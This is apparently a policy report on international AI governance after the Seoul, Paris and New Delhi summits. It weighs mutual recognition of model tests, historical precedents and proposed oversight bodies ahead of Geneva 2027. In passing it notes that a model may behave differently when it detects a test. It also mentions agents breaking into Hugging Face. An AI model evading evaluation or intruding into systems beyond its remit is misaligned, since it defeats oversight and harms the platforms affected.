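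The yearly audits that Illinois will require from 2028 may be more suitable for recognition. According to METR, large developers will have to publish a redacted copy of each audit report. The auditor checks whether the company wrote a safety framework, followed it and published the required reports, but not whether its models are safe. The AI Office could therefore treat such an audit as good evidence that a company follows its own procedures, but should not accept it as a finding that the virus model's risk was acceptable.

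### Four precedents outside AI

Faveri and colleagues studied four earlier attempts to make technical systems or rules work together. The closest precedent for AI testing comes from nanomaterials. In 2011, the Commission recommended defining a nanomaterial as a material in which at least half the particles measure between 1 and 100 nanometres. But laboratories had no reliable common method for measuring the particles, and they classified identical materials differently. An EU project called NanoDefine, with 29 partners from 11 countries, evaluated more than 40 measuring techniques, wrote 23 standard procedures and built a software tool to help people choose a method. Laboratories adopted the procedures, and the Commission cited the project when it revised the definition in 2022.

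Governments are in a similar position with AI, having agreed that biological weapons are a concern but not on how to measure a model's contribution to one. The nanotechnology case also shows the problem with writing a definition before finding ways to measure what it covers. The comparison fails in one respect, because a model may behave differently when it detects a test, whereas a particle stays the same size under a microscope. Faveri and colleagues concede that nanotechnology may not capture problems specific to generative AI.

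The second case shows the risk of rigid formats. The EU's INSPIRE directive of 2007 required member states to make their maps and environmental data compatible. According to Faveri and colleagues, only Belgium wrote it into national law by the 2009 deadline, and the other 26 countries faced legal proceedings. By 2023, more than 95% of the required data sets were available through one website, and shared river data had improved flood forecasting along the Rhine. But 35% of the water data sets were out of date, and Greece and Italy ran separate systems for EU and national use. The specifications worked well for fixed maps but poorly for live sensors.

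A reporting template for AI could run into the same problems as INSPIRE if governments fixed every field before they knew what future models would do. Companies might also keep one set of records for the regulator and another for their own decisions. However, the Commission could take a reluctant government to court over INSPIRE, an advantage the summits lack.

Countries can share telecommunications standards and still have reason to distrust each other. Delegates from 20 countries agreed on common rules for telegraphs in Paris in 1865, and within a decade direct lines linked Europe's main economic centres. But Britain cut Germany's undersea cables in 1914, and in 1917 it intercepted a secret German telegram that helped bring the United States into the First World War. After Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in 2013, network engineers increasingly adopted designs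 that verify every user and connection instead of trusting anyone already inside the network.

The American restrictions of June 2026 are an uncomfortable parallel, because a European regulator that depended entirely on American tests would have had little to fall back on when access stopped. But every country earned more from its telegraph lines once they reached further, while a regulator earns nothing when a foreign colleague reads its reports. Governments will therefore need another reason to keep sharing, such as early warning of incidents.

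Internet engineers settled on a small set of common protocols and let people build almost anything on top. This approach beat a more elaborate rival developed through ISO and backed by France and other European countries. Faveri and colleagues credit both the engineers' practical methods and the American government, which adopted the protocols on its own networks and used its purchasing power to spread them. Countries have since fragmented the web by blocking content and imposing conflicting rules.

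For AI, this supports a short common core, perhaps a standard test record and a first incident notice, to which each government can add its own requirements. The comparison is weakest on feedback, because an engineer knows within seconds whether a message has arrived, while a regulator may not find out for years whether a risk assessment was any good. A poor standard could therefore spread as easily as a sound one.

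Faveri and colleagues acknowledge that all four cases are mainly European or North American. China's work on AI standards and ASEAN's digital economy agreement might have suggested different lessons about how much governments should direct the process.

### Would recognition favour the weakest rules?

An obvious objection to mutual recognition is that companies would seek approval from the most lenient authority and use it everywhere else. That authority might welcome the business. Stricter governments would then have to accept its decisions or damage the agreement by refusing them, and those that refused could face trade threats.

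Governments have no common risk thresholds, so one might approve a model that another would hold back. This is a good reason for them not to recognise each other's decisions on release. If they negotiated a shared threshold today, it might be low. CSIS found that the most demanding state bills in the United States failed, while those closer to existing industry practice became law.

The objection is much weaker for test results, because the AI Office could accept a British measurement and still apply a stricter limit than Britain does. Careless testing would still be a problem, but the AI Office could guard against it by repeating parts of tests and dropping any institute whose results it could not reproduce.

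SB 53 has safeguards that would also suit a wider agreement. Any rules the state accepts in place of its own must be at least substantially equivalent, a breach of them counts as a breach of its own law, and the state can withdraw its acceptance. With these safeguards, a company that chose a foreign reporting system because it was poorly enforced could still be fined by the authority it was trying to avoid.

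Governments could start with tests of whether a model can help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They could agree on who may run the tests and what records to share, and leave each regulator to decide whether the model may go on sale.

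## Bodies that could carry commitments from one summit to the next

Even if governments agreed on who may test models for biological weapons risk and which records to share, someone would have to check a year later whether they had kept to the agreement, and nobody in the summit series has that job. Governments, the UN and AI companies have recently founded or proposed several bodies that might do it, but most have other purposes and none has yet reviewed a summit commitment.

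### Why promises lapse

Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines* reported the Seoul ministers' promise on shared risk thresholds. The promise lapsed when France took over as host and chose other topics. The summit series had no permanent office to put thresholds on the agenda, collect drafts or remind anyone of the deadline. Nobody was responsible for reporting that the Paris summit had passed without proposals, so no government had to explain why there were none.

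The Paris signatories looked to four other conferences in 2025, including one in Kigali and China's World AI Conference, as occasions to follow up on their commitments. None of the four belonged to the summit series, and their organisers had no duty to put the Paris text on the programme.

France's latest initiative has the same weakness. On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 leaders, company heads and researchers, many of them by video, to launch a Paris Call for AI Safety. Governments, developers and researchers promised a common framework for evaluating models, which would build on the International Network's work, and a public repository of results that are safe to publish, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). Developers also promised to let qualified outsiders evaluate their models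 and to have ways of shutting the models down.

The French presidency called the declaration the first to bring together company commitments to a coordinated international response on the most advanced models. Sixteen companies had made more specific commitments at Seoul two and a half years earlier, so the claim is accurate only if it refers to companies and governments signing the same text.

The French announcement gave no timetable or penalties (Libnanews, *International security of the AI*, 2026). Only six states signed at first: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The list of participants included the American treasury secretary but no EU representative (dpa-AFX, *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken*). A plan for common evaluations that leaves out the AI Office, the only regulator that can demand access to a model under the AI Act, will need a lot of revision later.

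The work that has lasted had people assigned to it. The International Network has a coordinator and meets regularly. The promise to publish safety frameworks had a deadline, and METR, an outside organisation, kept a list of who had met it.

### The International AI Safety Report

The best example of lasting work is the International AI Safety Report, which reviews the scientific evidence on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI and how to manage those risks. Governments backed the idea at Bletchley, and Britain commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead the work. His team published an interim version days before the Seoul summit, the first full edition shortly before Paris and the second shortly before New Delhi.

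About 100 independent experts contribute to each full edition. Around 30 countries, together with the EU, the OECD and the UN, have nominated people to a panel that advises on the drafts, but the chair and the writers decide what goes in. Britain's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat, so the report kept its staff and its chair each time the summit moved to a new host. France and India could not have cancelled the report when they hosted, although they could have ignored it.

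Officials can use the report as a shared account of the evidence before they negotiate. It makes no policy recommendations, so governments that disagree about regulation can still accept it, but the United States declined to back the second edition. Bengio also helped write the safety chapter of the EU code, which links the two projects informally.

That edition counted 12 companies that had published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, which is the closest the series has come to a progress report on the Seoul commitments. But it described how the industry manages risk and did not assess each signatory, so readers cannot learn from it whether a particular company kept its promise to hold back dangerous models.

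It would take an existing team little work to list each summit promise and its current status in an annex. But the scientists would then be assessing the governments that nominate their advisers, and some of those governments might leave, so a separate body would protect the science better.

### The candidates

| Body or proposal | US and China | Main task | How it would check promises | Status in early December 2026 |
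|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue and Scientific Panel | Both | Discussion among all states; scientific reports | No review of summit promises | First dialogue held in July 2026 |
| G7 | US only | Political agreement | Leaves AI reporting to the OECD | Active |
| G20 | Both | Political agreement | No procedure for AI | Britain presides in 2027 |
| OECD | US only | Principles, data and reporting | Companies report voluntarily | Active |
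| Technology Stability Board (Canada) | Undecided | Evaluation of models before release | Peer review, if it copies its financial model | Proposed |
| Standards body (Hassabis) | US would lead | Industry standards | Supervision of companies, if it copies its financial model | Proposed |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | American companies | Standards for tests and incident reports | Certified auditors; powers not set out | Launch planned by early 2027 |
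| New institution (Finland and Norway) | Neither | Standards, verification, emergency meetings | Not yet defined | Call open for signature |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | China only | Cooperation and development | Not among its stated aims | 29 states signed the founding agreement |
| Manchester Compact (Britain) | Both, if the whole G20 joins | Principles on human control | Independent checks, not yet defined | Proposed |

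### The United Nations

The UN's big advantage is its broad membership. Global Issues' *International community to lay foundations for urgently needed AI governance* (2025) cites a 2024 UN finding that 118 countries belonged to none of the main international initiatives on AI governance, and only seven belonged to all of them.

The General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance to fill this gap, and El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide* calls it the first international AI forum to bring together all 193 UN member states. Roberto Viola, speaking for the EU, made the same point in *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), a statement published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS).

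The Scientific Panel has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and report to the Dialogue. The General Assembly appointed them over American objections. In June, the EU was still looking forward to the panel's first report, according to the EEAS's *EU Statement* (2026). The panel's work overlaps heavily with Bengio's, so governments may eventually question the need for two summaries of the same research.

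*Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (de Mooij, 2026), a New York University paper funded by Norway, argues that the UN should take the lead. The UN would find it difficult to follow up on the summit promises because smaller groups made them outside the UN. UN diplomats have no mandate to ask South Korea about the Seoul Declaration, which most UN members never signed, and China could reasonably refuse to discuss it.

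### The G7, the G20 and the OECD

The G7 has the same problem as the summits, because its presidency changes every year and it has no secretariat. It therefore handed reporting on the Hiroshima code to the OECD, which has permanent staff and a core budget funded by its members. Summit governments could do the same without creating a new body.

The OECD's weakness is its membership, which does not include China. The OECD also hosts a wider AI partnership of 46 countries, but countries can join only by endorsing principles that some of them had no say in, as a former G20 negotiator who presented the OECD's AI principles to that group concedes in the Perfil essay *El lastre geopolítico de la gobernanza de la IA*.

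The G20 includes the United States and China, and Britain will hold its presidency in 2027. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a Manchester Compact under which governments would agree that humans must always keep control of AI. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Burnham has not explained who would do the checking or what would happen to a country that did not comply. For now, the compact is therefore another set of promises that somebody would need to follow up.

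According to Uuk, the EU's technology commissioner, Virkkunen, is pursuing global rules through the G7, the G20 and the UN at the same time. Britain and Norway also want their initiatives to support each other, and their ministers promised dialogue on "more complementary and interoperable" governance in the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*. This is encouraging, but it commits them only to talk.

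### Canada's board

Canada's proposal began at the G7 summit in Évian in June 2026. Hemmadi (2026) reports in *G7 leaders and tech CEOs look for common front on AI standards* that OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested a forum where countries could set standards for AI, and that Prime Minister Mark Carney compared it to the Financial Stability Board. Carney publicly called for a "technology stability" body in September, according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026).

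Canada seems to be describing two different bodies. Carney's comparison suggests a group of regulators who agree on standards and review each other. But in Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, said the board would evaluate models before release to see whether they do what they are supposed to. The Financial Stability Board doesn't do the equivalent, which would be inspecting banks. A board that reviewed governments would need only documents, but one that tested models would need access to them, and the US government could cut off access to American models with a letter, as it did in June.

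On 3 December, Solomon told reporters that the matter had become more urgent but did not confirm that the board would be set up (Global News, *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board*, 2026). The three civil society groups that wrote to EU leaders in November want the EU to support the board.

### The companies' bodies

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body in the summer of 2026. Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*, which criticises the idea, says that the industry would fund the body and that Hassabis modelled it on FINRA, which writes and enforces rules for American brokers. Hemmadi reports that at Évian both Hassabis and Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted the United States to lead any international effort.

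Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have since planned a body of their own, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), it would set standards for testing models before release and reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors. The companies first wanted federal oversight, but the draft executive order to provide it did not win enough support inside the White House.

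The loss of federal oversight matters. American brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to FINRA, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules and can overrule its decisions. An AI company, however, could presumably leave the Standards Authority if it disliked a finding. In September, when Amodei asked for looser antitrust rules so that companies could cooperate on safety, Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, made a related complaint that a few companies in Silicon Valley should not be "setting the bar". His complaint is fair, even though Cohere competes with those companies.

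The authority could still be useful to governments. If all three companies reported incidents in the same format and used auditors who met the same standard, a public body could build on that work. But the authority would be a poor judge of whether its own founders had kept their Seoul commitments.

### Finland, Norway and China

In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), leaders asked companies for mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, and asked governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

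Twenty states and the European Commission supported the call when it appeared on 21 September 2026. Some accounts give the number as 22 countries, apparently by counting the 22 people who signed, two of whom are Finnish. More than 30 leaders had endorsed it by late October, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories.

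The power to convene states would be new. If several institutes found today that a model could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, each government would decide separately whether to react, and some would learn of the finding from the news. Under the leaders' call, the finding could trigger a meeting. But as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes, the leaders did not specify the thresholds, so governments would first have to finish setting them, which is work they abandoned after Seoul.

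Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, would personally like a body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, but left the form open because some governments distrust the UN. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, sees the G7 and G20 as more focused places to advance the idea, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026).

China has moved faster. Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed, on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Perfil reports 38 members, perhaps because it counted countries that joined later. The founders include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, and the headquarters are in Shanghai.

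The stated aim of the global AI cooperation organization is AI that is beneficial, safe and fair. *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, reports that President Xi Jinping presented the organization as an answer to the call of the Global South. That makes it well suited to follow up on the access and training promises in the New Delhi Declaration. It is less likely to review what was agreed at the Seoul summit, because China never signed the government texts from that meeting.

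The rival camps partly overlap. Kazakhstan's president signed the Finnish and Norwegian call two months after his country joined China's organisation, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, has welcomed both. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicted that several overlapping institutions would emerge because AI's challenges are too varied, and the politics too difficult, for any single body. That prediction now looks right. Any of these bodies could still keep a single record of who promised what for the others to use.

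### How the Financial Stability Board works

The G20 created the Financial Stability Board in 2009, after the financial crisis. Its members include finance ministries, central banks and regulators from 24 countries and territories, among them the United States and China. EU bodies and organisations such as the International Monetary Fund are also members. The Bank for International Settlements, owned by central banks, hosts the board's small secretariat in Basel and provides most of its funding. Carney chaired the board from 2011 to 2018, which helps explain why he thought of it.

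The board's charter creates no legal rights or obligations. Members commit themselves to applying international financial standards and to letting other members review them. A typical peer review goes like this:

1. The members choose a country, or a topic that affects many countries.
2. The authorities concerned answer a detailed questionnaire.
3. Experts from other members examine the answers with help from the secretariat.
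4. The members discuss a draft, and the authorities under review can respond.
5. The board publishes the report with its recommendations.
6. Members report later on what they have done, and the board sends progress reports to the G20.

The main pressure comes from publishing the reviews. Finance ministers don't want an official report, which investors may also read, to describe their country's bank rules as the weakest in the group. But this pressure has limits. In 2014, the Basel Committee, which writes the global rules for banks and runs similar reviews, found the EU's capital rules "materially non-compliant". For years afterwards, the EU kept some of the exceptions that had led to that finding.

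### Putting a Seoul commitment through a review

Suppose that in March 2025, a month after the deadline for publishing safety frameworks, an AI board with the same procedure had reviewed Seoul commitment II, on risk thresholds, with a focus on biological weapons.

The board would send its questions to governments, because the financial body it is modelled on reviews authorities rather than banks. The companies that had accepted the Seoul commitments by then were headquartered in six countries: the United States, China, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, Canada and France. Each government would describe its companies' thresholds for biological risk and list any unpublished details it had received. Experts from, say, Japan, Kenya and Britain would compare the answers with the companies' published frameworks.

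Missing frameworks would have been the easiest finding to make and the most embarrassing. METR's list for that month had no framework from six of the original 16 companies: IBM, Inflection AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, Mistral AI and Zhipu.ai. Five of the six governments would have had at least one company to ask about. The exception was Canada, whose only signatory, Cohere, had a framework on the list.

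A second review a year later could compare successive versions of each framework, which is nobody's job now. If a company had first promised to hold back any model that could help a novice make a virus, and then changed "help" to "reliably guide", the reviewers could print both versions next to the company's explanation. They could also ask the company's home government whether it had seen the test results behind the change.

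But reviewers would struggle to answer the most important question, which is whether a company's threshold is too high. People who review bank rules can measure them against a common standard for capital. The Seoul commitments let each company choose its own threshold, so reviewers could confirm that a company had set and explained one, but they would have no agreed standard for judging it.

The governments might also refuse to answer, because companies made these promises and the leaders at Seoul only "noted" them. The American government could say that it never committed to making Meta or xAI keep their promises. France could at least point to Mistral AI's legal duties under the AI Act.

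Timing is another problem, because a thorough peer review can take most of a year and a company may release several models in that time. An AI board would need to keep a public register, update it whenever a company changed its framework, and carry out full reviews at longer intervals.

The procedure suits the Seoul ministers' promise on shared thresholds much better, because governments made that promise themselves and it had a deadline. A review in February 2025 could have reported in one sentence that there were no proposals. Each government would then have had to say whether it still intended to produce any, and the French hosts would have found the subject harder to drop.

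### Trager's case for a standards body

Trager (2026), who helps lead the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, argued for a stronger body in *Foreign Affairs* on 3 December. He sees little chance that the United States and China will soon agree on a binding treaty about the pace of AI development. But he thinks governments could build an international standards body within months, without signing a treaty or sending inspectors into companies.

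His main model is the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. The G7 created it in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration. It has grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards. It judges whether countries' laws and regulators are good enough, and puts those that fail on a grey list or a black list. Members then have to apply extra scrutiny to transactions involving blacklisted countries. Many banks stop doing business there, because a mistake could lead to billions in fines and the loss of their access to dollars.

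An AI body would work similarly. Its members might agree to ban the development of models that pose severe biological risks, require outside safety evaluations, and allow AI to build its own successors only under strict supervision and with a way to stop it. The body would certify countries whose rules met the standards. Members could refuse to buy AI products from uncertified countries, or to sell them chips, cloud computing and the most capable models. Trager points out that the Netherlands makes the lithography machines used to produce advanced chips, Germany makes the optics and South Korea makes the memory, so countries without leading AI companies still have something to withhold. To monitor compliance, the body could collect data from the firms that supply computing power to frontier developers.

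Unlike the Financial Stability Board's method, this would create consequences for governments that ignore a bad review. It would also make home governments answerable for their companies, which the Seoul commitments failed to do.

The strongest objection is that such a body might be unable to punish the United States or China, the countries whose AI rules matter most. Blacklisting works in finance largely because banks everywhere need dollars and the United States helps enforce the rules. The Netherlands and South Korea depend heavily on the United States for defence, so it is hard to imagine either refusing to supply American chip companies because Congress had not passed an adequate safety law. Trager expects both the United States and China to join, particularly if their trading partners do. That is possible, but a body that could punish only small countries would have little effect on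 the companies that build frontier models.

Another objection is that good laws can fail in practice. Trager argues that compliance would be easy to verify because laws are public, so nobody would have to visit California to learn whether the United States requires companies to report incidents. But California had a reporting law when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and state officials decided that it did not cover the case. The Financial Action Task Force had the same problem, and since 2013 has assessed how well countries' measures work in addition to what their laws say. An AI body would have to do this too, which would take more time and access than reading statutes.

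Grey lists can also hurt people in countries that pose little danger. Trager acknowledges that the lists raise costs and deter investment in listed countries. A poor country with few AI experts that has never trained a dangerous model could fail a review because it has no regulator, and then lose access to models its hospitals use. The body could avoid much of this harm by listing only countries that host frontier developers or the data centres they train in.

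Trager's plan also needs shared standards, which governments have failed to write since Seoul. A body with staff and a deadline would probably do better than successive summit hosts have. But if it started with sanctions, its members would spend their first year arguing about who deserved them. Publishing reviews of existing promises would be a gentler start, and would show which governments were willing to be examined.

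### Geneva

The next chance to settle any of this is the Geneva summit on 21 and 22 June 2027. In August 2026 BAKOM, the Swiss communications office, set out two priorities: using AI as a driver of prosperity and progress for everyone, and encouraging its trustworthy, responsible and safe use. The second brings back safety, which the New Delhi Declaration never mentioned. BAKOM said the framework was open enough to take in new developments, so it could include severe risks, incident reporting or a review of past commitments.

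The Swiss government has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the particle physics laboratory CERN, as its delegate for the summit. She will help shape its direction and encourage possible initiatives. CERN has lasted since 1954 because its member states pay for a permanent organisation. The summits have no such organisation, and she should understand that gap better than most. Before the summit, governments, companies, researchers and civil society will be able to discuss the agenda at a series of events called Road to Geneva.

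BAKOM describes Geneva as the fifth summit in the series, but its announcement does not mention the commitments made at the first four. It also does not mention any plan to ask the companies that made commitments at Seoul for a progress report, return to shared thresholds or create a secretariat. However, the New Delhi companies' findings on how people use AI are due at Geneva.

Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr are among those trying to fill the agenda. In an article that PYMNTS summarises, they urge middle powers such as India, Japan and Brazil to arrive in Geneva with a joint safety programme and clear red lines. They suggest making access to these countries' combined markets conditional on testing before deployment and independent audits. Such an arrangement would be difficult to negotiate by June.

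It would be much easier to compile a list of what governments and companies promised at the first four summits, with a short account from each of what it has done. Switzerland could request these accounts during the Road to Geneva events and publish them before the summit, marking any that are missing. It could then pass the list to the United Arab Emirates, which will host in 2028 and is home to two of the companies on it.
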